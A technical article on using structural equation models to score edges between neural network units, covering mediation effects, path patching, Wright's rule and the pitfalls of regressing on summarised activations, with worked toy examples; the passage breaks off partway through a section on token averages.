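# Structural equation models of neural network internals: fitting edge scores and reading them causally

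## Networks as systems of equations, and what an edge score is

A structural equation model (SEM) is a set of equations in which each variable is a function of the variables that directly cause it. Economists, geneticists and sociologists have long fitted SEMs to systems whose inner workings they could not observe. Some researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained neural networks produce their outputs, now fit them to neural networks. They run a network on many inputs, record the values of its internal parts, and estimate equations that predict each part's value from the values of parts computed before it. The coefficients serve as edge scores, which are meant to measure how strongly one part influences another. This is an unusual use of SEMs, because anyone who has a network's weights already has its true equations.

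### The parts of a network

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic, with each layer computing new numbers from those in earlier layers. A unit is any internal part that an analyst treats as one variable, and its activation is its value on a given input. The most familiar unit is the neuron, which computes a weighted sum of its incoming numbers and applies a simple nonlinear function to the result. In image networks, the usual unit is a filter, a small pattern detector that a layer applies at every position in the image.

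Large language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe the residual stream as the channel that connects a transformer's layers. It is a running sum, one vector per token, to which each layer adds its output and from which later layers read. Within a layer, attention heads come first. Each head moves information from other positions in the text to the current one, with weights that depend on the content at both ends. A block of neurons follows and works on each position separately. Writing x for the stream as it enters a layer, and leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

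$$x' = x + \text{attention}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{neurons}(x').$$

An edge is an ordered pair of units in which the first is computed before the second and may feed into it. An edge can span most of the network because the residual stream is a sum, so the output of an early head is still in it many layers later.

Single neurons in language models often respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to explain a model in terms of them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separately trained network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero on any one input. Each number is an SAE feature, and people can often say what a feature responds to. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a feature in the small language model GPT-2 that is active on words ending in "-self".

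### Structural equations and interventions

A structural equation gives one variable as a function of its direct causes. Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference*, write it as

$$X_i := f_i(PA_i, N_i),$$

where PA stands for the "parents" of the variable, meaning those of its direct causes that are in the model, and N for noise, meaning everything else that affects it. They use the term "structural causal model" for a full set of such equations and treat "structural equation model" as a synonym. The sign := matters. It marks an assignment, which runs in one direction only. If C := 2B, then B fixes C, and rewriting this as B = C/2 is good algebra but a false account of what would happen if somebody changed C.

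A structural equation does more than summarize data, because it should still hold when someone sets the causes by hand. Setting a variable by hand is called an intervention. The intervention do(Z = z) replaces the equation for Z with the constant z and leaves every other equation unchanged. In a network, this means overwriting a unit's activation partway through a run and letting the rest of the computation proceed.

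A trained network fits this definition almost directly. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) write in a section heading of *The Hydra Effect* that "the compute graph is the causal graph". The input is the set of exogenous variables, which come from outside the model. The activations and outputs are the endogenous variables, which the equations determine, and the layers are the equations. McGrath and colleagues caution that a network can be a causal model in this sense without having learned anything about causes in the world.

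Unlike SEMs in the social sciences, this one has no noise terms in its equations, which matters a great deal for fitting. An economist's equation for income includes a noise term to account for luck and everything the survey did not measure. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives the example of a small chain in which the input determines a first layer of activations, the first layer determines a second, and the second determines the output. Once the input and any intervention are fixed, so is every activation. (A chatbot can answer the same question in two ways, usually because software picks each next word at random from the probabilities the network outputs.) So all the variation in a set of recorded activations comes from variation in the inputs.

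The choice of inputs is therefore part of the model, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines the SEM as the network together with a distribution of inputs. With the weights fixed, switching the inputs from arithmetic problems to film reviews can completely change the correlations between units, but it doesn't change the equations or the result of any given intervention on any given input.

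Outside machine learning, researchers mostly use interventions to discover which variables affect which. In a neural network, this reveals very little because the architecture is already known. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) observes that intervening on single neurons reveals a causal link to all the neurons downstream, and so reproduces the architecture. The open question about an edge is usually how much the first unit affects the second, and answering it requires a score.

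### Three things called a causal model

The phrase "causal model" has at least three meanings in this literature, and papers move between them without much warning.

It can mean the network's own equations. These are exact, complete and available to anyone who has the weights, but they are unreadable. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, call the low-level details of such systems "known, but opaque".

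It can also mean a fitted surrogate, a simpler set of equations estimated from recorded activations. Narendra and colleagues built one for image networks by predicting a summary of each filter's response from the summaries of the filters in the layer before. The surrogate of Yin and colleagues, called CircuitLasso, is linear. Each unit is a weighted sum of earlier units plus a remainder,

$$x_j = \sum_{i \text{ before } j} a_{ij}\, x_i + e_j,$$

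and the weight a is the edge score. The remainder e looks like the noise term of an ordinary SEM but has a different origin. Since nothing inside the network is random, Yin and colleagues interpret it as linearization error: the gap between what the network computes and the best that a weighted sum can do. They are also careful about the weights, which they use to rank connections and which, they write, nobody should take for exact causal effects.

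The remaining sense is a human-level description of the task, an algorithm that someone thinks the network might implement. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) represents each hypothesis as a deterministic causal model with its own input, inner and output nodes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tests such a model by matching its variables to places in the network, intervening on both, and checking whether the model and the network respond in the same way.

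*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a toy case, logical "and", that shows how much the senses can differ. The human-level model stores the first input in one variable and the second in another, and returns true if both are true. The network has two hidden neurons and returns true when their sum exceeds 1.8. The model and the network give the same output on all four possible inputs.

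On the input (false, true), the two neurons take the values −0.34 and 0.94. Their sum is 1.2 below the threshold, so the network outputs false, as does the human-level model. Overwriting the first neuron with 0.60, its value on the input (true, true), raises the sum to 1.54, and the network still outputs false. The corresponding change in the human-level model is to set its first variable to true, which changes its output to true. So the human-level model correctly describes the network's behaviour but not what these two neurons do. Geiger and colleagues show that the match becomes perfect if one rotates the pair of activations by 20 degrees and uses the rotated coordinates as the variables.

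The boundaries between the senses are not sharp. *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) fits a surrogate whose variables are meant to be human-understandable concepts, and learns it from interventions. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that any network has a trivial causal model with a single hidden variable equal to the output, which is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. The distinction is still useful because an edge score belongs to one of these objects, and a coefficient from a surrogate is primarily a fact about the surrogate.

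### Why fit a surrogate at all

If the true equations are available, estimating approximate ones looks perverse. The reasons that researchers give are mostly practical.

Yin and colleagues worked with 32,768 SAE features at each of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, a very small model by current standards. That makes about 1.07 billion possible edges between two neighbouring layers. Running a separate experiment for each edge is infeasible, but a penalised regression can consider them together and set most of them to zero.

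A sparse list of weighted connections between nameable features is also easier for a person to read than the weight matrices. SAE features give a further reason to fit a regression, because they do not appear in the network's own equations. Writing a feature in layer 10 as an exact function of layer 9 would require decoding the features of layer 9, adding back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, running the layer, and encoding the result. A regression relates the features directly, but ignores the reconstruction error.

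The reason authors stress most is speed. A common way to measure a filter's importance is to remove it, retrain the network and see how much accuracy falls. Narendra and colleagues compared this method with their surrogate, which is built once and needs no retraining. Yin and colleagues report that their regression took an average of 16.3 seconds per task on 17 benchmark tasks, against 33.7 and 49.1 seconds for two established methods that approximate interventions with gradients. In a separate experiment on Gemma-2-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, they selected the relevant SAE features in 107 seconds, while an intervention-based method took 908.

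These savings are somewhere between two- and ninefold, smaller than one might expect from claims of scalability. The compute needed to fit one layer's features to another's by regression also grows with the square of the number of features. Saving compute is a strong reason to use a surrogate instead of one-at-a-time interventions, but a fairly modest reason to use one instead of gradient methods.

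### Association, intervention and four kinds of edge score

A surrogate fitted to ordinary runs learns from association. For variables X and Y, association concerns E[Y | X = x], the average of Y over the inputs on which X happened to equal x. Intervention concerns E[Y | do(X = x)], the average of Y over all inputs when someone forces X to equal x.

How well one unit's activation predicts another's can differ by any amount from how strongly the first unit influences the second. Suppose an image network has a filter that responds to grass and, in a later layer, a filter that responds to cows. Over a collection of farm photographs, a strong response from the grass filter is a good reason to expect one from the cow filter, but setting the grass filter to zero might leave the cow filter's response unchanged. Prediction can be measured directly from recordings of ordinary runs, but estimating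 influence from them requires further assumptions.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats every explanation of a network as a surrogate built to answer a chosen set of questions, and proposes that authors state those questions. Least-squares regression on recorded activations finds the equations that best predict activations on inputs like the recorded ones. Reading its coefficients as influences uses the surrogate for a purpose it was not optimised for. This sometimes works well, but a good fit does not establish that the coefficients measure influence.

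Regression is only one source of edge scores. There are four in common use:

- Scores from weights come straight from the learned parameters that link two units, without running the network on any input.
- Scores from regression are coefficients in equations fitted to recorded activations.
- Scores from gradients use the derivative of a later unit, or of the output, with respect to the earlier unit at a particular input.
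- Scores from interventions are the change in a later unit, or in the output, when someone replaces the earlier unit's activation; in activation patching the replacement is the activation from another input.

All four appear as numbers on arrows in a diagram, so readers can easily forget that they come from different operations and may disagree.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Real networks are too large for anyone to work out what the right score for an edge should be. A network with two inputs, three internal units and one output does not have this problem. Let the inputs U1 and U2 be independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

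$$A = U_1, \qquad B = U_1 + 0.5\,U_2, \qquad C = 2B, \qquad Y = 3C - B.$$

A and B make up the first layer, and C makes up the second. The output Y takes C as input, and also B through a connection that bypasses C, much as a late layer of a transformer can receive an early layer's output through the residual stream. All the equations are linear and have no noise terms. For example, the input U1 = 1, U2 = 2 gives A = 1, B = 2, C = 4 and Y = 10.

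An analyst who knew only the order of computation would have five candidate edges to score: A to C, B to C, A to Y, B to Y and C to Y. The equations contain terms for only B to C, B to Y and C to Y, because no later unit takes A as an input.

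## The causal effect that an edge score could measure

The effect of B on Y in this small network depends on what happens to C. If someone raises B by 1 and lets everything downstream respond, C rises by 2, which adds 6 to Y, while the connection that bypasses C subtracts 1, so Y rises by 5. If someone raises B by 1 but holds C at its old value, Y falls by 1. Both numbers are correct, though they have opposite signs, so anyone who wants a causal edge score has to decide which effect it should measure. The options come from research on mediation, which studies how one variable affects another through the variables in between.

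### Total, direct and indirect effects

Let X be the variable we change from a reference value x\* to x, Y the later variable of interest, and Z everything in between. $Y_x$ is the value of Y when we set X to x and let the rest of the system respond, and $Y_{x,z}$ is its value when we set X to x and Z to z. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives the following definitions for a single case, here a single input to the network. Averaging over inputs gives the population versions.

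The total effect is the whole change in Y:

$$TE = Y_x - Y_{x^*}.$$

The controlled direct effect is the change in Y while someone holds Z at a chosen value z:

$$CDE(z) = Y_{x,z} - Y_{x^*,z}.$$

There can be a different controlled direct effect for every z. The natural direct effect avoids the choice by holding Z at whatever value it had before X changed:

$$NDE = Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}} - Y_{x^*}.$$

The natural indirect effect does the reverse. X stays where it was, and Z takes the value it would have had if X had changed:

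$$NIE = Y_{x^*,\,Z_x} - Y_{x^*}.$$

Before the natural direct effect had that name, Robins and Greenland (1992) called it the "pure" direct effect in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, where they studied how to separate the two kinds of effect.

Controlled and natural direct effects can differ. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin if and only if he gets a certain drug, and the drug works only in the presence of aspirin. The controlled direct effect of the drug is positive when aspirin intake is fixed at a normal dose. The natural direct effect is zero, because it holds aspirin intake at what the patient would take without the drug, which is none, and the drug doesn't work without aspirin.

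In the small network, the input U1 = 1, U2 = 2 gave B = 2, C = 4 and Y = 10. The input U1 = 3, U2 = 2 gives B = 4, C = 8 and Y = 20, so moving B from 2 to 4 has a total effect of 10 on Y. Holding C at 4 while B moves gives Y = 12 − 4 = 8, a direct effect of −2. Keeping B at 2 for the bypass while C rises to 8 gives Y = 24 − 2 = 22, an indirect effect of 12. Per unit of B, the total, direct and indirect effects are 5, −1 and 6. The direct effect would be the same if C were held at a value other than 4.

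An effect is direct only relative to a list of variables. An analyst who left C out of the model would correctly find that the direct effect of B on Y in that model is 5.

Natural effects are hard to measure in people. Robins and Greenland showed that a trial which randomises only the exposure can't separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions, even if every subject goes through both conditions. The natural direct effect of a drug depends on how a treated patient would fare with the aspirin intake they would have had untreated, and researchers can rarely test the same person twice under otherwise identical conditions. In a network, an analyst can run the same input as often as necessary, record Z in one run and insert it into another, so natural effects can be measured with a few extra runs.

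### Changing one edge at a time

Holding variables constant cannot isolate an indirect effect, because the direct link from X to Y stays open whatever happens to the variables in between. Pearl's solution is to change what an equation takes as input instead of fixing the variable itself. His real-world example is a law that forbids employers to ask about applicants' gender, which closes the direct edge from gender to hiring but leaves open the path through qualifications.

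The general version is the path-specific effect. Choose a set of edges g. For each variable, split its parents into those that reach it by an edge in g and those that don't, and replace its equation by

$$f_i^*(PA_i) = f_i\big(PA_i(g),\; PA_i^*(\bar g)\big),$$

where the parents in g take their new values and the others keep the values they had under x\*. The path-specific effect is the total effect of X on Y in this altered system. Natural direct and indirect effects are special cases.

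An edge intervention is the simplest use of the idea. The receiving unit gets the sender's altered value, every other unit that takes input from the sender gets the original value, and units after the receiver respond as usual.

In a network, the bookkeeping is exact. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, whose outputs add to a running sum:

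$$G(x) = f_1\big(f_0(x) + x\big) + f_0(x) + x.$$

The input x occurs four times, once for each path from input to output. They give every occurrence its own copy,

$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1\big(f_0(x_3) + x_2\big) + f_0(x_1) + x_0,$$

and feed a different input to x₃ alone. This changes the path through both layers and no other. They point out that the result equals Pearl's path-specific effect, while replacing a unit's whole output, as ordinary activation patching does, measures the natural indirect effect through that unit.

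They also used the method to test a published explanation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. In the simplest version of that explanation, only a few paths carry the information these heads use. Keeping only those paths explained 28.2% of the behaviour of a two-layer network, on a scale where 0% is as bad as ignoring the induction heads and 100% is perfect. Adding paths that carry much the same information through other first-layer heads raised this to 48.6%. So even in a tiny model, many edges that look unimportant individually can matter together, and a method that sets most edges to zero could miss their combined effect.

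### Path patching in a transformer

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching to work out how GPT-2 small picks the right name to finish a sentence. In their example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary". For each sentence they made an altered version with three unrelated names. To measure the edge from one attention head to another, the procedure is in outline:

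1. Run the model on the original and the altered sentence, and record every activation.
2. Run the original sentence again with the sending head's output replaced by its value on the altered sentence. Hold all other heads at their original outputs, so that the change can reach the receiver only directly. Record the input that the receiver would now get.
3. Run the original sentence once more, give the recorded input to the receiver alone, let everything after it respond, and read the output.

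If the blocks of neurons count as units too, the second step reduces to arithmetic. The residual stream is a sum, so the receiver's altered input is

$$r' = r - h(\text{original}) + h(\text{altered}),$$

where r is the stream at the receiver and h is the sender's output. All other units go on reading r.

Wang and colleagues measured the model's preference for the right name by the logit difference. A logit is the score a model assigns to a candidate next word before converting scores to probabilities, and the difference between "Mary" and "John" averaged 3.56. They then patched the direct edge from each head to the output. This sharply lowered the difference for three heads, which copy the correct name, and raised it for two others. Finally, they patched edges from earlier heads into the queries of the three copying heads (a head's query determines which positions it attends to) and found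 four earlier heads that affected the logit difference.

They let the direct paths between heads run through blocks of neurons, so their effect of one head on another includes whatever those blocks do to the signal. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) treats the blocks as units, so one can patch the route from the tenth block straight to the output separately from the route through the eleventh. Two papers can therefore report different "direct effects" for the same head and both be right about the network.

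*APP* (2025) calls path patching one of the most widely used techniques for finding circuits. But the result of path patching can change with the pairs of inputs chosen for the intervention.

### Two quantities that go by the name of edge score

In the experiment on queries, Wang and colleagues changed the input to the name-copying heads but measured the effect at the output, as a change in logit difference. They also measured attention in the name-copying heads themselves, which attended more to "John" and less to "Mary" after all four earlier heads were patched at once. The two results measure different things, but papers call both the importance or strength of an edge.

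The local effect of an edge is the change in the receiving unit. If the sender i moves from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ while the receiver's other parents stay put, it is

$$f_j(x_i', \text{other parents}) - f_j(x_i, \text{other parents}),$$

which is a controlled direct effect. The output effect of an edge is the change in the network's final output when the altered signal passes through that edge and everything after it responds. Research on circuits mostly uses the output effect. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, write it as

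$$\big|\,L(x_{\text{clean}} \mid do(E = e_{\text{corr}})) - L(x_{\text{clean}})\,\big|.$$

Here L is a measure of the output (such as the logit difference), E is the value the edge carries, and $e_{\text{corr}}$ is the value it would carry on a corrupted input. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, average the change over a dataset and keep its sign. By their count, this takes two model runs per edge, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, has 386,713 edges. Many authors therefore approximate the formula with gradients.

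The choice matters because the score largely determines the circuit. According to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), researchers generally take the smallest set of top-ranked edges that preserves enough of the model's behaviour, usually at least 80%, and algorithms differ mainly in how they compute the score. *MINAR* (2026) applies the same kind of score to networks that process graphs.

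For the small network, both effects follow from the equations. The table gives them per unit of change in the sender.

| Edge | Local effect | Output effect |
|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | 2 | 6 |
| A to Y | 0 | 0 |
| B to Y | −1 | −1 |
| C to Y | 3 | 3 |

The strongest edge is C to Y by local effect and B to C by output effect. The two measures could disagree much more in a larger network. An edge with a huge local effect has zero output effect if the unit it feeds into doesn't affect the output.

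Patching measures the effect of an actual replacement, not the effect per unit. Between the two inputs above, B changes by 2 and C by 4, so patching either B to C or C to Y changes the output by 12. The two edges now have equal scores, which seems reasonable, since everything C passes on came from B. But comparing patching scores with coefficients requires accounting for how much each sender changed.

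The edge from B to Y reduces the output, so a method that kept only edges with a positive effect would drop it and give Y as 6B. *APP* warns that automatically discovered circuits may omit components that lower performance. The absolute value in Syed and colleagues' formula prevents this, but it also hides whether the edge raises or lowers the output.

A structural equation for an internal unit has that unit on its left-hand side, so its coefficients can only be local effects on that unit. This is true of CircuitLasso, the regression method of Yin and colleagues. Its edge scores measure a different quantity from those of Syed and colleagues, so the two could rank the same edges differently even if both were perfectly accurate.

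### Wright's rule

In a linear network, the effect carried by a path is the product of the coefficients along it, and the total effect is the sum of the effects carried by all the paths. This rule comes from path analysis, which the geneticist Sewall Wright developed in the 1920s. For B and Y, it gives 2 × 3 = 6 along the path through C and −1 along the bypass, for a total of 5.

The rule follows from substitution. Let $w_{ij}$ be the coefficient of unit i in the equation for unit j, and $t_{ij}$ the total effect of i on j per unit. A change in i reaches j either directly or through some other parent k of j, so

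$$t_{ij} = w_{ij} + \sum_k t_{ik}\, w_{kj}.$$

Collecting the coefficients in a matrix W and the total effects in a matrix T, this becomes T = W + TW, and substituting repeatedly for T gives

$$T = W + W^2 + W^3 + \dots$$

Each entry of W² sums the products along all two-edge paths between two units, each entry of W³ does the same for three-edge paths, and so on. The series stops because no path in the network returns to its starting point. The output effect of an edge is its local effect times the receiver's total effect on the output. For the edge from B to C, this is 2 × 3.

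All of this needs linear equations, because only then does an edge pass on the same amount per unit change in the sender, whatever the values of the sender and the other units. Without linearity, the direct and indirect effects may not add up to the total effect, as in Pearl's example of a patient who takes aspirin exactly when he gets a drug. Let X be 1 if he gets the drug and Z be 1 if he takes aspirin, so that Z = X, and let recovery be Y = XZ. The total effect of the drug is 1. The natural direct effect is 0, because Z stays at 0, and the natural indirect effect is also 0, because aspirin does nothing without the drug.

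Pearl proves that, in general, the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the reverse change, from x back to x\*. Taking aspirin away from the treated patient has an effect of −1, and 0 − (−1) = 1. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects add up to the total. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) explains that Robins and Greenland's definition makes them add up here too, by measuring the indirect effect with the drug already present. This definition assigns the patient's whole recovery to the indirect path. When there is an interaction, the division into direct and indirect effects is therefore partly a convention.

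Transformers contain many such products, because the weights in an attention head depend on the text. Wu and Barez note that corrupting two edges together does not always change the output by the sum of their separate effects.

### Whether an edge matters, and how much

Researchers have also intervened on edges by changing weights. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) give an early example for image networks in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*. They multiply a unit's outgoing weights to selected units in the next layer by zero or by a fraction, and leave all other weights unchanged. Multiplying by zero has the same effect on the selected receivers as setting the sender to zero for them only, so this is an edge intervention, though it usually covers several edges at once. They then measure the change in the network's score for a class over many images, and use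 a z-test to check whether the average change differs from zero.

The procedure works backwards from the output. It counts a unit as necessary if removing it significantly lowers the class score, and as distracting if removing it raises the score. The necessary units become the receivers for the next round, one layer earlier. Ahmad and colleagues applied this to LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and to larger networks including ResNet18. In 1,000 repetitions with different fractions, the procedure found between 98% and 100% of the important units every time.

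That is good evidence that the selection doesn't depend on the fraction. It is weaker evidence that the selected units have a large effect, because a significance test checks whether an average effect is zero, not how large it is. With 10,000 images, an average effect of a fiftieth of its standard deviation across images would pass the usual 5% threshold.

Trained weights are almost never exactly zero, so a sufficiently sensitive test for any effect between single neurons only recovers the known wiring. *The Tangled Web They Weave* therefore counts a dependence only if the change in the target neuron exceeds a margin scaled to that neuron. Even so, the method's maps of dependences between groups of neurons were comparable in size for randomly initialised and trained networks. The presence of a link is therefore weak evidence of what a network has learned, and its strength is best judged against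 the strength of links in an untrained network.

Regression coefficients are attractive for this reason, since they express strength on a continuous scale and in principle cost no interventions at all.

### When a regression coefficient equals a direct effect

Suppose an analyst records activations and regresses each unit on the units before it. The case for reading a coefficient causally rests on five premises:

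1. There is one definite way to set each variable.
2. The analyst knows the order in which the variables arise.
3. No common cause of the variables is missing from the model.
4. The causes vary separately in the data.
5. The equation has the right form.

If all five hold, the coefficient of X in the equation for Y equals the direct effect of X on Y per unit of X, up to sampling error.

Premise 1 gives the conclusion a meaning. A controlled direct effect compares values of Y under particular settings of X and Z, and *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* stresses that it has no application where nobody can describe a well-defined intervention on Z. Premise 2 ensures that the regression predicts effects from causes. Premise 3 connects the recordings to the intervention. Pearl shows that if X and Z together contain all the parents of Y, and the remaining influences on the variables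 are independent of each other, then

$$E[Y \mid X = x, Z = z] = E[Y \mid do(X = x, Z = z)].$$

Without it, adjusting for the intermediate variables can give the wrong answer. Robins and Greenland showed that this method, then the most common way to estimate a direct effect, can be biased.

Premise 4 means that the data contain cases where X differs while Z stays the same, so the averages on the left-hand side of this equation can be compared. Premise 5 allows one number to summarise the comparison, because if the equation for Y is linear, the difference between the averages at x and x\* is the coefficient times (x − x\*), whatever the value of z. Only the equation for Y has to be linear for this. To turn the coefficient into an effect on the output by Wright's rule, every equation between Y and the network's output must be linear too.

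Premise 2 always holds for a neural network because the architecture fixes the order of computation. Social scientists rarely have this guarantee for their variables. The other four premises depend on the choice of units, the inputs and the kind of regression. If one of them fails, a coefficient may still be close to the direct effect, but we would need separate evidence or a different argument to show it.

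## Choosing the variables: from activations to single numbers

A regression works on a table with one row per input and one column per variable. This table is easy to fill in for the small network with units A, B and C, because each unit takes one value on each input. Units in real networks usually take many values on each input. An image filter's response to one picture is a matrix with one entry per position, and a neuron in a transformer has a separate value at every token. An analyst therefore needs a rule for reducing these values to one number, and the rule determines what the edge scores measure.

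For a filter, a common choice is the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries in its activation matrix. This measures how strongly the filter responds overall but discards where it responds and with what sign. Thresholding the norm discards more, because it keeps only whether the norm is high or low. For text, *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes three options. The last token's activation can reflect everything before it, the mean treats all tokens equally, and the maximum picks up signals that occur in only a few tokens but is sensitive to outliers. The last token worked best for detecting environmental content and the maximum for social and governance content, so no option is best in general, even for prediction.

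### A surrogate built from filter norms

Narendra and colleagues provide an early case, and a useful one because they tested their surrogate as a whole. They studied three image classifiers, VGG19, ResNet32 and the much smaller LeNet5, on CIFAR10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Their procedure was:

1. Take the graph from the architecture, with an edge from every filter in one layer to every filter in the next.
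2. Reduce each filter's response to each picture to one number, either a norm or a bit.
3. Set a random 10% of a layer's filters to zero and record how the filters downstream respond, so that the data include some interventions.
4. Fit one regression per filter, which predicts its number from those of all the filters in the layer before.

They chose regressions because the usual alternative, a table of probabilities for every combination of causes, would need about 10⁷⁷ entries for a filter with 256 binary parents. The zeroing in step 3 is valuable because it picks filters at random, regardless of what is in the picture, and so separates filters that normally respond together. The coefficients still partly reflect ordinary variation between pictures, since most filters keep their natural values.

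Narendra and colleagues tested the norm version by running the fitted equations end to end, using each layer's predictions as the next layer's inputs. The last column of the table shows the difference in accuracy between the network and this surrogate. If both accuracies come from the same pictures, the network and its surrogate must disagree on at least that share of them.

| Network | Network accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Minimum disagreement |
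|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 0.910 | 0.902 | 0.8% |
| ResNet32 | 0.924 | 0.727 | 19.7% |
| LeNet5 | 0.706 | 0.830 | 12.4% |

A surrogate used to explain a network should reproduce the network's mistakes. By this standard, the surrogate for LeNet5 is a bad description of it. LeNet5 misclassified 29.4% of the pictures and its surrogate only 17%, so on at least 12.4% of the pictures the surrogate was right where LeNet5 was wrong. Narendra and colleagues call all three accuracies satisfactory and don't explain why this surrogate outperformed its network. Perhaps they fitted the final equations to the correct labels instead of the network's outputs, which would have let the surrogate learn part of the task independently of LeNet5.

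Similar accuracies are weak evidence too. VGG19 and its surrogate could disagree on up to 18.8% of the pictures if they never got the same one wrong. The share of pictures on which they give the same answer would be a better measure, and computing it requires no extra runs.

ResNet32 has connections that skip layers, and a graph that links each layer only to the next leaves them out. This omission may partly explain why its surrogate did so badly.

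### Good equations, bad surrogate

In the binary version, a filter's bit was 1 if its norm was below its average plus σ, a measure of spread. When each equation was tested separately, the best method, a random forest, predicted these bits with an average accuracy of 98.7%. But when run end to end, the binary surrogate classified pictures less accurately than random guessing. Narendra and colleagues suspect that reducing a filter to one bit loses too much information.

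That is probably right, but there are other reasons for the gap. One is that the bits are easy to guess. If σ is the standard deviation and the norms are roughly bell-shaped, about 84% of the bits are 1, so an equation that always predicts 1 is right 84% of the time without having learned anything. Errors also accumulate in an end-to-end run, because each equation receives predicted values of its parents instead of the recorded values used to test it alone. At 98.7% accuracy, a layer of 512 filters contains about seven wrong bits, and every equation in the next layer takes them as inputs. Lost information alone should not push accuracy below chance, which suggests that some of the errors were systematic.

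Narendra and colleagues then used the norm version to rank the filters of VGG19. They set one filter's norm to zero in the equations and took the drop in the surrogate's accuracy as that filter's importance. They list the three most and three least important filters in each of nine layers, but report no comparison with the effect of removing the same filters from VGG19 itself, so the ranking is an untested prediction. The comparison would have taken little compute, because zeroing a filter without retraining takes one pass over the pictures. They did remove filters from the real networks in order of variance, but only to support the idea that variance indicates importance.

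*Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, by Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg, replaces the units with learned features before reducing them to single numbers. They trained three or four autoencoders at different depths of an image network. Each autoencoder converts its layer's activations into a set of "feature images". It is trained to make these images sparse and smooth and, most importantly, to let the rest of the network reach the same classification from them. They then zeroed each feature image with probability 0.1, averaged each one over its positions, sorted the averages into two bins, and fitted a probability model in which each layer depends on the one before. In a pedestrian detector, a feature that seemed to trace a person's outline had an average effect of 0.097 on the classification, compared with 0.0007 for one that responded to feet.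 These effects were also computed by querying the fitted model.

### Setting a summary to a value

Both teams intervened only by zeroing. For a summary such as a norm, zero is special.

Suppose a unit's activation is a pair of numbers, and an analyst records only its norm. The activations (3, 4) and (5, 0) both have norm 5. A later unit with weights (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, so it gets −1 from (3, 4) and 5 from (5, 0). Across all pairs with norm 5, it can get anything from −7.07 to 7.07. Setting the norm to 5 therefore has no single effect on the later unit, although setting it to 0 does, because only (0, 0) has norm 0.

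The assumption of well-defined interventions, premise 1 of the causal reading, requires that there be only one way to set each variable, or that all the ways have the same effect. Spirtes and Scheines give a hypothetical example in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, where total cholesterol is medium if a patient has either high LDL and low HDL or the reverse. The risk of heart disease is 0.8 in the first case and 0.1 in the second, so setting total cholesterol to medium could raise the risk or lower it. Setting it to low has one effect, because both kinds must then be low. If the two ways of reaching medium carried the same risk, setting it to medium would also have one effect.

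A randomised trial would give one number that depended on how the trial's drug happened to change LDL and HDL, and the results would not reveal this dependence. A regression on norms likewise gives one coefficient, which depends on the patterns that happened to occur in the data. Even for zeroing, where the intervention is clear, the coefficient can mislead about individual inputs. A linear equation in the norm predicts the same change for (3, 4) as for (5, 0), because both have norm 5, but zeroing raises the later unit by 1 for (3, 4) and lowers it by 5 for (5, 0).

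*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) argues that an intervention on an aggregate must specify how its components change. An analyst could decide, for example, that changing a norm means multiplying every entry by the same factor. Raising the norm by 10% would then move the later unit from −1 to −1.1 for one input and from 5 to 5.5 for the other. The effect is now definite for each input, but the two effects still have opposite signs.

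Another remedy is to choose a better summary. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states only if they have the same effect, and uses the groups as the values of the variable. If a later unit weights the two numbers by 1 and −1, the right summary is their difference. But a filter usually feeds into hundreds of others, each with its own weights, so a summary that suits one will generally be wrong for the rest.

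### Averages over tokens

Averaging over tokens has the same problem. For example, in a text of two tokens, an attention head might spread its attention evenly over the current token and any earlier ones. In models like GPT-2, a token can't receive information from later tokens, so if an earlier unit has the values x₁ and x₂ at the two tokens, the head passes on x₁ at the first and (x₁ + x₂)/2 at the second. The table shows how this affects the averages.

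| Earlier unit's values | Their average | Head's outputs | Their average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 2 | (4, 2) | 3 |
| (0, 4) | 2 | (0, 2) | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 2 | (2, 2) | 2 |
| (3, −3) | 0 | (3, 0) | 1.5 |

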